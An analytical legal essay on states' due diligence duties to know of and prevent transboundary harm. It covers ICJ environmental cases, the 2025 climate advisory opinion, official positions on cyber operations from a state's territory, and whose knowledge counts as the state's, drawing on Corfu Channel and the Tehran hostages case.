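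In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties. Uruguay should not have authorised or built anything, even foundations, while the treaty's procedure for informing and negotiating with Argentina was still running. Once the negotiations had failed, it could go ahead at its own risk. According to the press release, the Court did not find that Uruguay had breached its substantive duties to protect the river. Argentina had also argued that the need for precaution obliged Uruguay to prove the mill harmless. The Court rejected this at paragraph 164, so the claimant must normally prove its case even when a project is risky.

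A state must assess a project that carries a risk, but it may not know whether the project does until somebody has assessed it. The International Court of Justice dealt with this problem in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, which share a border along the San Juan River. Nicaragua had dredged the river, and Costa Rica had started building a road of about 160 kilometres, most of it along the bank. The *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) sets out a state's duties in stages (para. 104). Before starting a project, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm across the border. If there is, it must carry out a full impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the neighbour and consult it in good faith, where this is needed to decide on precautions. The Court also said that these duties cover any activity that might cause such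 harm, not only industry.

Nicaragua had studied the dredging in 2006 and concluded that it would not significantly affect the flow of the neighbouring Colorado River. Experts for both sides later agreed. The Court therefore found no risk of significant harm, and held that Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or give notification.

Costa Rica had started building the road before studying its effects. It said a border emergency had left no time for an assessment, but it had declared the emergency after the work began, and the road would take years to complete. Its studies of 2012, 2013 and 2015 dealt with damage the road had already done. The Court held that they could not replace a study of future risk, and that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess the project.

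Yet the road did little harm. It contributed at most 2 per cent of the river's total sediment load, and the International Court of Justice (2015) found that Costa Rica had not breached its substantive environmental obligations. So a state can breach the duty to find out even when no serious harm follows. The penalty is light, however. In both the pulp mills case and the road case, the Court treated its declaration that the state had broken the law as a sufficient remedy for the procedural breach. A government that cared only about money would worry about breaching the duty mainly because it might also have to pay for an accident.

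The 2015 judgment does not settle whether a state does wrong by failing to check a project that turns out to carry no risk. The Court's statement that a state must ascertain whether a risk exists suggests that it does. But when the Court turned to Nicaragua, it asked whether the dredging was in fact risky, not whether the 2006 study had been a good enough check. It would be better to treat the failure to check as a wrong in itself, because a state that doesn't check takes the same chance with its neighbour's safety whether or not the project turns out to be risky.

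The Court also lets each state decide what an assessment must contain, provided the state takes account of the project's size and likely effects and carries out the assessment with due diligence. A government can exploit this by commissioning a superficial study that finds no risk. An affected neighbour would then have to show that the study was careless, probably using its own experts and often without access to the site.

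### The climate opinion and the Rabat resolution

The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly, contains the Court's most detailed account of what due diligence requires a state to learn. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but they are the Court's considered view of the law.

The Court held that states must "actively pursue the scientific information" they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is (para. 283). The standard of care depends partly on what the science shows. It becomes more demanding where generally accepted evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable, and it may become more demanding as knowledge improves. On its own, this would give governments a reason to fund less research, but the duty to pursue information removes most of that incentive, at least for states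 that can afford to comply.

The Court made an exception for states that lack the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it properly. Such a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption (para. 292), and a state's obligations grow as its capacity does. The Court quoted the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, which says that a state with a well-developed economy can be expected to take greater care.

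Scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting either. The Court adopted a passage from a 2011 opinion on seabed mining by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (para. 294). This is the precautionary approach, by which governments should not postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is incomplete. A state must do much more once the evidence is strong, but the Court did not say how much it must do when the evidence is more than plausible but not yet strong.

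It also warned that a state cannot always judge activities one at a time (para. 276). Several projects may each be harmless but cause significant harm together, so a government that assesses each one separately could truthfully report that it had found no risk.

Lawyers should be careful about applying the opinion's strongest language to other risks. The Court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" and asked for heightened vigilance because climate change threatens every state and because it regarded the risk as indisputably established by the UN's panel of climate scientists. Few other dangers have an equivalent body to tell governments what the evidence shows. Where experts disagree about whether a danger is real, the opinion supports precaution and further inquiry better than it supports a stringent standard.

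A month later the Institut de Droit International, a private association of leading international lawyers founded in 1873, adopted a resolution at its meeting in Rabat. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) concerns the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Article 3 gives five factors that affect how much care a state must take:

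- the probability and degree of the risk;
- scientific knowledge and technological information;
- the technologies available;
- international rules and standards;
- each state's capabilities and resources.

The standard rises with greater risk, better science, cheaper safety equipment, tighter international standards and a richer government. The Institute of International Law describes it as variable, and some of these factors can also lower it, most obviously when a government lacks resources. The factors include the state of scientific knowledge but not what the government actually knew.

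The resolution goes further on when a state must start investigating. Under article 5, a state must assess an activity before allowing it if there are "plausible indications" that it may cause harm. The Court used the same phrase in its climate opinion for risks that a state may not ignore, but in 2015 it had required a full assessment only where there was a risk of significant harm. The lower threshold makes sense for the high seas, because no neighbour lives there to notice a danger and complain. The Institut also held that any state may take up a breach, even if the harm does not affect it. But its members act as individual experts, and governments have not accepted that a plausible indication is enough everywhere.

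### Do the rules reach beyond the environment?

Almost all of this law comes from disputes about rivers, smoke and the climate. A government accused of ignoring some other kind of danger can object, with some justification, that these rules were never meant to cover that danger.

Impact assessments became a legal duty because states had been writing them into their own laws since the 1970s. The Commission counted about 70 developing countries with such laws, in addition to those in North America and Europe. No comparable practice exists for most other dangers. The Commission also limited its 2001 articles to harm from the "physical consequences" of an activity, to exclude effects such as those of monetary policy. Oyarzábal, the Argentine member of the Commission who warned against careless transfers between fields, would treat the duty not to harm neighbours as the general foundation. In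 his scheme, the threshold of significant harm and the requirement of an impact assessment belong to its environmental branch.

Environmental lawyers borrowed due diligence from other fields. It emerged in the nineteenth century from the law of neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property (Ridings, 2024, *La diligence due en droit international*). The Court's own cases on it start with *Corfu Channel*, which concerned naval mines. When the Court defined the duty to prevent climate harm in 2025, it took the key passage, on using all means reasonably available, from the Bosnian genocide case. Since environmental law draws on cases about mines and genocide, it would be strange if other fields could not draw on environmental law.

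The 2001 articles also apply more broadly than is often assumed. The International Law Commission defined harm to include damage to people, property and the environment, and one of its examples is a stockpile of weapons. According to Oyarzábal, several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has no threshold of significance. This shows some support among governments for a broader duty, though arguments in one set of proceedings are not settled practice.

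The reply is more convincing for the general duty than for the particular procedures. If a government must make reasonable efforts to learn whether a chemical store could poison a neighbouring city, it is hard to see why it could ignore a laboratory whose viruses might infect that city. Both are physical dangers on its territory, and it can inspect both. But it does not follow that the laboratory needs a formal impact assessment, or that the government must wait up to six months for the neighbour's comments before licensing it, as the 2001 articles provide. Those details depend on treaties and practice, and someone would have to show that similar treaties and practice exist for laboratories.

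Deliberate misuse is harder to bring under the Commission's articles. The Commission said that the articles cover a weapons stockpile because it might explode, not because somebody might use the weapons in a war, since their use is not a consequence of storing them. By the same reasoning, the articles would cover a virus that leaks from the laboratory, but probably not one that a terrorist steals and releases.

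For that kind of danger, the older law of neutrality may be a better guide than environmental law, because it dealt with private people who used a neutral country to prepare attacks on others. In the *Alabama* arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States asked for active vigilance in proportion to the danger. The International Law Commission thinks the tribunal leaned towards the American definition. The tribunal also criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient". This view rested on rules specially agreed for the case, but it means a government cannot defend its ignorance by saying that its inspectors had no legal power to enter the shipyard.

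## What states say about knowledge of cyber operations from their territory

Governments have said more about what a state must know for cyber operations than for any other private digital activity. A cyber operation uses computers to break into, disrupt or damage other computers. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn, keeps a public collection of official views. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* quotes 24 governments and the African Union on a state's duty to stop such operations from its territory.

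Part of the reason is that an attack can start in one country, pass through servers in another and shut down a hospital in a third within seconds. Private companies own most of the equipment involved, so officials in the first two countries may not notice the attack. The victim often cannot prove who carried it out. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) point out in *Cyber Due Diligence* that attackers disguise their location with virtual private networks and false internet addresses.

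Victims therefore have good reason to complain about the state where the servers are, whoever is using them. Britain benefited from the same approach in 1949, when it proved that Albania knew of the mines without proving who had laid them. Unlike a minefield, which stays in one place for weeks, a cyber attacker can move to servers in another country overnight.

### Whether the duty binds at all

In 2015 a UN group of government-appointed experts agreed on a voluntary, non-binding norm of responsible behaviour that a state should not knowingly let anyone commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory by digital means. In the final report of the UN OEWG, a working group that ran from 2021 to 2025, states reaffirmed that such norms are voluntary.

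Britain said in 2021 that because states had called the norm non-binding, there was not yet enough state practice to establish a customary rule for cyberspace. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. The United States said the same year that it had not identified the practice and legal belief needed for a general duty. But it added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it, without explaining the source of that obligation.

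In 2020, Israel warned against borrowing rules from environmental law, where a government typically controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, such as a polluting power plant. Cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised, and Israel saw governments helping each other there voluntarily, not because they felt legally bound. New Zealand likewise wrote in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) that it was "not yet convinced" that a specific cyber duty exists. Canada is less sceptical. It expects states to act on what they know, and noted in 2022 that the voluntary norms do not rule out a binding rule, a question it was still studying.

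CCDCOE treats the duty of due diligence as existing law and lists twelve governments that agree, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The African Union, Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland have also described it as an obligation. Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who led the expert project discussed below, argues in *In Defense of Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2015) that a general principle covers a new activity unless states have excluded it, so nobody has to prove a separate rule for computers.

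The British argument is the weakest of these, because a report that every participant must approve shows only what the most reluctant of them would accept. Israel is right that a government has less control over the internet than over a power plant, but that is mainly a reason to expect less of governments. Schmitt already limits the duty to measures that are feasible and reasonable. The 1949 rule also came from a case about mines in which nobody had shown that Albania controlled the minelayers.

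Schmitt's presumption, however, carries over only what the general principle already contained, and the 1949 principle covered states that *knowingly* allowed harmful use of their territory. So there is a fairly strong case that a government must act against an attack it knows about. A government that wants to extend this duty to attacks a state should have known about needs further support, even though most governments that do so cite the Corfu judgment.

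Some of the reluctance is practical. Schmitt thought the duty would weigh most heavily on countries with many connected computers, because criminals can take these over and use them against others. In 2015 he named the United States, France, Italy and Germany as having the highest rates of malware infection. But France, Italy and Germany have since accepted the duty, so the burden can't fully explain the reluctance.

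Another concern is how a victim may respond. If a state breaks a binding duty, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make the other state comply. A government that ignored hackers on its territory might then face a lawful cyber operation against its own networks. Schmitt sees this as the main benefit of the duty, since victims otherwise have few lawful ways to respond to private hackers abroad. Jensen and Watts (2017), in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, warn that the duty might significantly harm security and stability. Both may be right, because governments could also use the added ways to respond by claiming to be victims.

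### How the expert manuals changed

In 2009 the Tallinn centre invited twenty international lawyers to work out how existing law applies to cyber operations. The first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, includes only rules they all agreed on, and its commentary records their disagreements.

The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a state must not knowingly allow computer systems on its territory to be used for acts that unlawfully harm other states. They did not agree on whether constructive knowledge was enough, meaning that the state should have known, even if it "fails to use due care" (commentary quoted in Bannelier-Christakis 2015, *Cyber Diligence*). They were also divided on whether a state must act on an attack that it knows is coming, whether it must monitor for malicious activity, and whether it has any duty when an attack only passes through its territory.

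A second group published a new edition in 2017. It included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus, after criticism that the first group was too Western. More than fifty states accepted a Dutch government offer to comment on drafts. The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, who belonged to both groups, writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018) that the new edition accepts constructive knowledge where a state would have known of the harm in the normal course of events, or objectively should have known. But the edition does not require states to take preventive measures or monitor their networks.

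New state practice is unlikely to explain this change. In November 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, was still complaining of a "relative vacuum" of public state practice in the field. Schmitt reported that at least one important state had resisted the duty at a meeting of government lawyers in May 2015. The change probably owes more to a different group of experts considering the same materials for longer. Jensen stresses that the experts were giving their opinion of existing law and had no power to make law.

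A few governments have adopted language from Tallinn Manual 2.0. Norway stated in 2021 that a state should have known of an operation if it would have become aware of it "in the normal course of events". Ireland cited the manual in 2023 for the measures a state must take. Because governments have some power to make international law, these statements are better evidence of the law than the manual is, but they don't independently confirm that the manual's account of the earlier law was correct.

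### What the official positions require

The table below uses the texts collected by CCDCOE, except for New Zealand's, which is the 2025 version.

| Position | What the state must know | Is the duty binding? |
|---|---|---|
| African Union, 2024 | It knows or should have known of the act | Yes |
| Austria, 2024 | It is or should be aware of the activity | Yes |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | It knows or should have known of the act | Yes |
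| Czech Republic, 2024 | It is aware, or should reasonably be expected to be | Yes |
| Ireland, 2023 | Constructive knowledge can be enough, if established "to an appropriate level" | Yes |
| Norway, 2021 | It knows or objectively should have known | Yes |
| Australia, 2020 | It is aware of the act | CCDCOE counts it as a yes, but the text says "should" |
| Canada, 2022 | It has knowledge of the activity | Undecided |
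| China, 2021 | It "knowingly" allows the use of its territory | Worded as an obligation ("shall") |
| United States, 2021 | Someone has notified it | Has not identified a general duty |
| New Zealand, 2025 | Actual knowledge only, if a duty exists | Not convinced |

Most governments that accept a binding duty and go into any detail about knowledge, including the Netherlands, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland, say the duty also applies when a state should have known of an operation. The African Union's common position extends this support well beyond Europe. But New Zealand expressly rejects the wider test, and Australia, China and the United States have not adopted it. In June 2026, *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), still listed the required level of knowledge among the unresolved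 questions.

Some of the texts are also unclear about what knowledge they require. The African Union refers in one paragraph to an act that a state "knows or should have known" about, and in the next says that the duty arises only if the state has knowledge. It then returns to what the state "has reason to know". It probably uses "knowledge" to cover both actual and constructive knowledge, but a government accused under this text would surely argue that the duty requires actual knowledge. Ireland accepts constructive knowledge but says that states lack a shared understanding of when it is enough.

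Canada's position may be closer to the wider test than its wording implies. Canada says a state with limited technical capabilities would probably not be expected to respond to an activity it had failed to detect. By that reasoning, a state with strong capabilities might be held responsible for failing to detect the same activity.

China's sentence is also unusual because it covers the use of a state's territory for digital activities that "undermine national security or interests", whereas the 1949 principle protected the *rights* of other states. A newspaper website that criticises a foreign government might damage that government's interests without infringing its rights. China's standard requires more knowledge than Austria's, but it potentially applies to a much wider range of activities.

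All these statements are general, and none of the governments was responding to a specific accusation when it made them. A government may interpret its own statement more narrowly after hackers on its territory have shut down another country's power grid. According to ComplexDiscovery, five NATO members, including Albania, had still published no position on international law in cyberspace by early 2026.

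### How specific the knowledge must be

A government does not need to know who is behind an attack. The Netherlands and Norway both say it makes no difference whether the attacker is a state or a private group, or whether the attacker is in the country. The Netherlands gives the example of an attack that uses servers abroad. It says it could ask the country where the servers are to shut them down, even if no one had established that a state was responsible.

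Officials still need enough detail to find the servers. A list of internet addresses and times may be all they need, but they learn almost nothing from a complaint that "attacks are coming from your country."

The UN norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which in general only states can commit, so a government could reply that it knew about criminals on its territory but not that they were breaking international law. Coco and de Souza Dias prefer the wording of the 1949 judgment, "acts contrary to the rights of other states", because it also fits private hackers. Under either wording, it makes more sense to ask whether officials knew the facts than whether they classified them correctly, because otherwise a government could put off its duty by seeking another legal opinion.

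Norway says it is more likely that a state should have known about a cyber operation if the attackers used publicly known and easily detected malicious software than if they used something sophisticated and new. Similarly, Albania's look-outs would have been more likely to see minelaying on a clear night than in thick fog. Sweden also accepts that the difficulty of discovering private hackers affects what a state should have known about them.

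Coco and de Souza Dias also mention a proposal by Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, an international lawyer, to presume that a government knows of an attack when it comes from non-commercial systems under that government's exclusive control. The government could rebut the presumption. This would go further than the 1949 judgment, which refused to shift the burden of proof merely because a state controlled the territory. The presumption is easier to justify for a ministry's own computers than for a whole coastline, but hackers can break into those computers, so the government must have a realistic chance to show that they did.

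Governments and experts disagree more about attacks that have not begun. Suppose the police learn that a gang plans to attack a foreign hospital in three months, and they know the target and the software it will use. The second *Tallinn Manual* limits the duty to operations that are under way or at most imminent, and Canada likewise refers to "ongoing or temporally imminent" activities. On that view, the police could wait. Ireland would expect a state to take reasonable preventive measures once it is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out a harmful operation. Coco and de Souza Dias reach the same result, arguing that the duty depends on how much information and certainty the state has, not on how soon the attack will come.

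Their view is better. Three months' warning gives the police more options than three minutes', and it would be strange if the duty began only when most of those options were gone. The manual's limit helps protect governments from being blamed for knowing vaguely that hackers exist, but requiring specific information does that just as well. Japan's position is a cautious example of this approach. At the least, it would require a state to act on a credible notification that a group on its territory, which it supports financially or otherwise, may be involved in an operation against a target such as another country's critical infrastructure.

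Costa Rica goes further than any of these. Besides the Corfu Channel duty, it says states have a separate duty to prevent digital activities from causing significant transboundary harm, even when the activities are lawful or cause no physical damage. It mentions disinformation campaigns that harm individuals. Costa Rica's position extends the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which cover only physical consequences. A government would find it much harder to know which lawful speech will cause significant harm abroad than to know that a server is attacking a hospital.

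A state that an attack only passes through may learn of it too late to act. Bannelier-Christakis accepts that such a state has a duty in principle, but thinks it will seldom be responsible, because data crosses a country too quickly for anyone to react. But if attackers have taken over computers in the country and keep using them, officials can learn of it and shut the computers down.

### Notice from the victim

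A government that does not know what is happening on private servers may learn of it from the country under attack. In its 2021 report, as quoted by UNIDIR, the UN expert group said a state has the necessary knowledge when it is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of a wrongful act carried out from or through its territory. The group expected the state then to take feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop the activity.

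Notice has wider support than any other trigger, because some governments that doubt the duty still expect a notified state to act. The United States says so directly. In 2025, New Zealand added that it would expect a state that receives a credible notification to respond appropriately and in proportion to its capacity, but it presents this as an expectation about reasonable behaviour, not as law.

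Austria's 2024 position gives an example in which state A knows that a criminal hacker group is operating on its territory and targeting other states. The group encrypts all the files of state B's foreign ministry and demands a ransom. State B traces the activity to state A's territory but cannot clearly attribute the attack to state A itself. It notifies state A, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria concludes that state A has violated its duty.

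The example is slightly too easy, because state A already knew about the hackers. In a harder version, state A first hears of them from state B. The notice would prove that state A had received an allegation, but the allegation might be mistaken or invented, so receiving it should not count as knowing that it is true. State A would no longer have an excuse for not investigating, however, and if a competent investigation would have found the group, a court could fairly say that state A should have known about it from then on.

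Relying on notice leaves the victim in a weak position. Jensen describes terrorists in one country who attack another through servers in a third. Neither the country where the terrorists are nor the one with the servers has to monitor its networks, so both will probably learn of the attack only after the victim has suffered enough harm to investigate and trace it. The victim must then wait while each government decides whether it believes the report, what it can do and which measures to take. The victim cannot take countermeasures until one of those states breaks a duty, because countermeasures are available only against states. Jensen adds that some governments use private hackers so that they can deny involvement, and such a government has a reason to investigate slowly.

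To send a convincing notice, the victim may also have to reveal how it traced the attack, possibly to a government that is protecting the attackers. It would help if a state that finds a notice too vague had to say what was missing, as the International Court of Justice required of Russia under the treaty on terrorist financing. No comparable rule exists for cyber operations in general.

### Monitoring and privacy

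Most of the detailed positions reject a general duty for governments to monitor their networks. The Czech Republic says its duty does not require preventive monitoring of all activities in cyberspace. Costa Rica, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway say much the same, and so did the UN expert group in 2021. If governments had to monitor their networks, they would depend much less on notice from victims.

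A state can reject a duty to monitor everything and still expect some vigilance. Costa Rica expects "a reasonable degree of vigilance", and its examples of diligent behaviour include a law against cybercrime, a national contact point and a computer emergency response team, which receives reports of attacks and helps to deal with them. Austria says only that a state need not monitor the systems on its territory at all times. It also says each state must set up a minimum of government digital infrastructure and capacity so that it can exercise care.

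Coco and de Souza Dias think that setting up this minimum is probably an obligation of result, so a state that has done nothing cannot reply that it tried its best. The minimum still depends on the state's money and staff. Coco and de Souza Dias do not think a state must actively search for attacks. That makes the duty less demanding than the law on environmental risk, which requires a state to find out whether a project is dangerous.

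A state can consistently be held to what it should have known without being required to look, if the test covers mainly information that reaches a reasonably organised government anyway, such as reports to its emergency team, police files and public warnings from security companies. The African Union's text supports this reading because it ties the assessment of knowledge to the information and resources available to the state. A government would then be at fault if nobody opened the emergency team's inbox for a month, but not if it missed an unreported attack that only a search of private traffic would have revealed.

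Karine Bannelier-Christakis, a French international lawyer, argues for more than this, reasoning that due diligence includes preventing harm as well as reacting to it, and that a state can't prevent what it does not see. She relies on the passage on monitoring private operators in the 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, and notes that the French government treated monitoring as central to dealing with cyber threats in its 2013 defence review.

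She acknowledges the main objection to the idea, which she calls a "slippery slope", and asks whether due diligence could become a pretext for eroding civil liberties, starting with privacy. She was writing soon after the disclosure of Prism, an American electronic surveillance programme. She answers that a duty towards other states can authorise only measures that international law already permits. The Court said in the Bosnian genocide case that states must act within the law even when trying to prevent genocide, and in December 2013 the UN General Assembly called on governments to review their surveillance practices to protect privacy. Austria and the Czech Republic have since written similar limits into their positions.

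This answer shows that the duty would not excuse unlawful surveillance, but not how much surveillance is lawful. Human rights law leaves governments some discretion, and a government that wants to read more of its citizens' messages could say that its neighbours' safety requires it. The comparison with pulp mills does not help much here, because an official who searches network traffic for attacks may also learn about thousands of people who have nothing to do with the attacks, whereas testing a mill's waste water gives an inspector information about the mill.

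The objection is much weaker against monitoring that does not involve reading messages. An emergency team can check whether government servers are sending out unusual volumes of data, or ask a hosting company to look into an address that several victims have reported. A court could reasonably expect this of a wealthy state without accepting that states have a general duty to monitor. Coco and de Souza Dias would also require a state that already has technology for anticipating attacks to use it as far as possible, within the limits of human rights law. That requirement may discourage governments from buying the technology.

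## Whose knowledge counts, and when it creates a duty to warn or prevent

A government's computer emergency team may spot an attack days before any minister hears of it. It is debatable whether the state knows about the attack in the meantime, because a state knows things only through the people who work for it. A court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the state's, and then what the state had to do with the information and how quickly.

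### From the look-out to the government

The majority in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* (1949) judgment inferred what "the Albanian Government" knew from what look-outs would have seen. It did not name any official in Tirana who knew, or explain how a soldier's observation became the government's knowledge. It placed the duty to warn the British ships on the "coastal authorities".

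The general rules on state responsibility attribute the official conduct of a village policeman or a regional office to the state, just as they do a minister's. But they do not settle whose *knowledge* counts as the state's.

There is a good argument for treating knowledge in the same way. If a soldier sees mines and raises no alarm, his silence is Albania's omission, and it makes little sense to judge it as though he had seen nothing. Otherwise a government could protect itself by telling its coastguards not to report dangers. The Court took a similar view in Avena (2004), a case about Mexicans on death row in the United States. It held that the authorities must tell a prisoner about his right to consular help once they realise that he is foreign, or have grounds to think he probably is. The relevant knowledge was mostly that of local police, and the United States was responsible for their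 failures.

Not everything a public employee knows counts as the state's knowledge. If a fisherman tells a schoolteacher in Saranda about the mines, that hardly means Albania knows of them. International law has no settled test for whose knowledge counts, but a sensible one would include what officials learn at work if their job includes acting on it or passing it on. That test would cover the harbour-master's knowledge but not the teacher's.

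Whose knowledge counts may also depend on the duty. When Bosnia accused Serbia of complicity in genocide, the Court asked what the leaders in Belgrade knew, because they decided whether to supply the Bosnian Serb army. A Serbian border guard's knowledge of the plan would not have made Serbia an accomplice, but it might count under a duty to warn, because he could have passed on a warning.

The Privy Council in London took this approach to companies in Meridian Global Funds v. Securities Commission (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. An investment manager had bought a large stake in a listed company without telling his board, and the law required his employer to disclose the stake once it knew of it. The judges asked whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under this particular law. They chose the manager's, since a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by keeping its board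 uninformed.

Look-outs can also be mistaken. The men at St George's Monastery reported on 22 October that the British ships were manoeuvring in combat formation, with soldiers on board. The International Court of Justice found that the ships had been sailing in line, one behind another, and that the "soldiers" were probably the cruisers' usual marines. A commander who receives a report like this does not yet know whether it is true.

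### What companies know, and what nobody puts together

If engineers at a private chemical plant know that a tank is about to fail, their knowledge is not attributed to the state, for the same reason that their conduct is not. State ownership of the company does not by itself change this. The state learns of the danger when the company reports it, an inspector finds it or an employee goes to the authorities. Laws that require companies to report dangers, including recent ones for AI developers, therefore affect what the state knows as well as what companies do.

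An exception applies when the state has given a private firm official powers, such as certifying that tanks are safe. The firm's conduct in using those powers then counts as the state's, and its findings probably should too. The International Law Commission (2001) accepted a version of this for risk assessments. It allows a non-governmental body to evaluate them for the state, but holds the state responsible for that body's conclusions.

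A harder case is a warning on page 312 of a report that a company has filed with a ministry and no official has read. The ministry has the information, but nobody there is aware of the danger. The state has constructive knowledge at most, and only if a competent official would have read that far.

Sometimes the relevant facts are spread across several agencies. Suppose that customs officers notice a salvage firm importing detonators, the harbour-master logs its boat leaving at night, and the police receive a complaint that its owner threatened a foreign ferry company. Together these facts suggest that the firm might be laying mines, but no official has considered that possibility.

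In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to add up what a bank's employees separately knew when deciding whether the bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. This rule would go too far if applied to a state, because a government with a million employees would "know" almost everything that anyone could deduce from its files. It is more accurate to say the state lacked actual knowledge, and then ask whether a reasonably organised government would have put the facts together in time. Judges should be cautious even then, because the three facts about the salvage firm look much more closely related after a ferry has sunk.

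The position is different when one agency knows the whole fact and fails to pass it on. If a naval surveyor charts the mines and his report never reaches the coastguard, the state still has actual knowledge. It should have a reasonable time to get the report to the coastguard, but any delay after that is its own fault.

### The two hours before the explosion

The International Court of Justice assumed the date most favourable to Albania, which was that the mines were laid on the last possible night, 21 to 22 October. Albania would then have had only a few hours to notify the shipping of every country, and the Court accepted that this would have been difficult and perhaps impossible.

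Warning the British squadron was another matter. At about 13:00 the look-out post at the monastery reported to the coastal commander that the ships were approaching. *Saumarez* struck the mine at 14:53 or 14:55. The Court thought it "perfectly possible" to use those two hours, less a few minutes, to warn the ships. It did not say how, but signalling by lamp or radio and sending out a motor boat were the obvious methods. (Firing a warning shot would have been unwise, because the British ships had orders to fire back.)

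The duty to warn the squadron therefore depended on Albania knowing both that mines lay in the channel and that ships were heading for them. The general duty to notify required only knowledge of the mines. Bannelier-Christakis infers from this part of the judgment that the time available to react is critical even when a state knows enough. If the squadron had appeared ten minutes before the explosion, Albania might have known both facts and still not have been at fault for failing to warn it, at least if the mines had been laid only hours earlier.

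Different Albanian officials may have held the two pieces of knowledge. If the archival evidence is right, and Captain Shtino, the coastal commander that day, was truthful in denying that he knew of any mines, then the leaders in Tirana knew about the mines, the officers at Saranda knew about the ships, and nobody at Saranda could have given a useful warning. That would not excuse Albania, because leaders who hide a minefield from their own coastal commander can't rely on his ignorance. If the mines had been there since mid-September, the leaders also had about a month to notify shipping in general.

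By the time *Volage* hit a mine, even a government that had known nothing beforehand would have realised that something was badly wrong in its waters. The British knew that too, so a warning would have helped *Volage* only if Albania could tell them something more, such as that there was a whole minefield.

### Four things a state may have to do

Lawyers often speak of a single duty to act on knowledge, although it can mean several things:

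- **Notifying** means telling everyone who might use the area. The state needs to know roughly where the danger is, and the notice can take days to reach every ship.
- **Warning** means reaching particular people before they are hurt. The state has to know that they are approaching as well as what threatens them.
- **Investigating** requires only a sign that something is wrong. The 1949 judgment called a judicial investigation "incumbent" on Albania after the explosions, whether or not Albania already knew their cause.
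- **Stopping the source** requires the state to know what or who the source is, and to have the power to do something about it.

Coco and de Souza Dias similarly distinguish between preventing, halting and redressing harm from cyber operations. A state that is too late to do one of these can still be in time to do another. If it learns of mines only when a ship hits them, it can no longer prevent that explosion, but it can close the channel and look for the minelayers.

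Warning requires less certainty than stopping the source of the danger because a mistaken warning usually does less harm. In principle, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the damage it would avert multiplied by the chance of that damage. Suppose a mine would do £840,000 of damage, roughly what the Court awarded Britain. If a warning would delay the squadron at a cost of £2,000, it is worth giving if the chance that the mine exists is greater than about 1 in 420. If stopping the minelayers meant seizing a foreign ship at a cost of £84,000, the chance would have to be greater than 1 in 10. The seizure might also wrong an innocent crew, which is a reason to require still more evidence.

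This explains why a low threshold for warnings is sensible, but the Court made Albania's duty depend on knowledge of the mines, not on a 1 in 420 suspicion. A very low threshold would also have a drawback that the example leaves out, since captains who hear too many false alarms stop listening to warnings.

A state also needs much less power to warn than to prevent. Albania had no navy and could hardly have swept the mines, but it could have sent a signal. Stopping the source of a danger may require ships, police and legal authority, and when outsiders are responsible, it also depends on how much the state can influence them. But if a government could easily stop minelayers, warning ships about the mines is not enough.

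### The embassy in Tehran

Iran in November 1979 is the clearest example of a state that knew of a danger, could have stopped it and did nothing. On 4 November, militants attacked the United States embassy in Tehran, overran it in about three hours and took the staff hostage. No police or soldiers intervened, despite repeated calls for help. The American chargé d'affaires, who headed the mission at the time, was in the Iranian foreign ministry during the attack.

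As the International Court of Justice's *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980) judgment explains, the militants were not at first acting for the state. Three days earlier, Iran's religious leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The Court thought it would be going too far to read this as an order to seize the embassy. It therefore examined Iran's own conduct, and concluded at paragraph 68 that the authorities:

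- were fully aware of their obligations to protect the embassy;
- were fully aware, from the appeals for help, of the urgent need to act;
- had the means to do so;
- "completely failed" to comply.

The finding that Iran had the means to act rests on comparisons with how it handled other incidents. When attackers seized the US embassy in Tehran in February 1979, the government sent Revolutionary Guards and a deputy prime minister, who quickly freed the ambassador. On 1 November the police protected the embassy from a large demonstration. Militants later took over the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz, and when an Iraqi consulate was invaded the next day, the authorities promptly removed the invaders. A state that acts in some cases and not in others will find it hard to argue that it lacked the means.

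The comparisons are less conclusive about who in Iran had the means. The prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, resigned on 5 November, and his ministers may not have been able to clear the embassy against Khomeini's wishes. The Court did not examine this and treated "the Iranian authorities" as one body. That seems right, because foreign diplomats should not lose their protection whenever the host government is divided.

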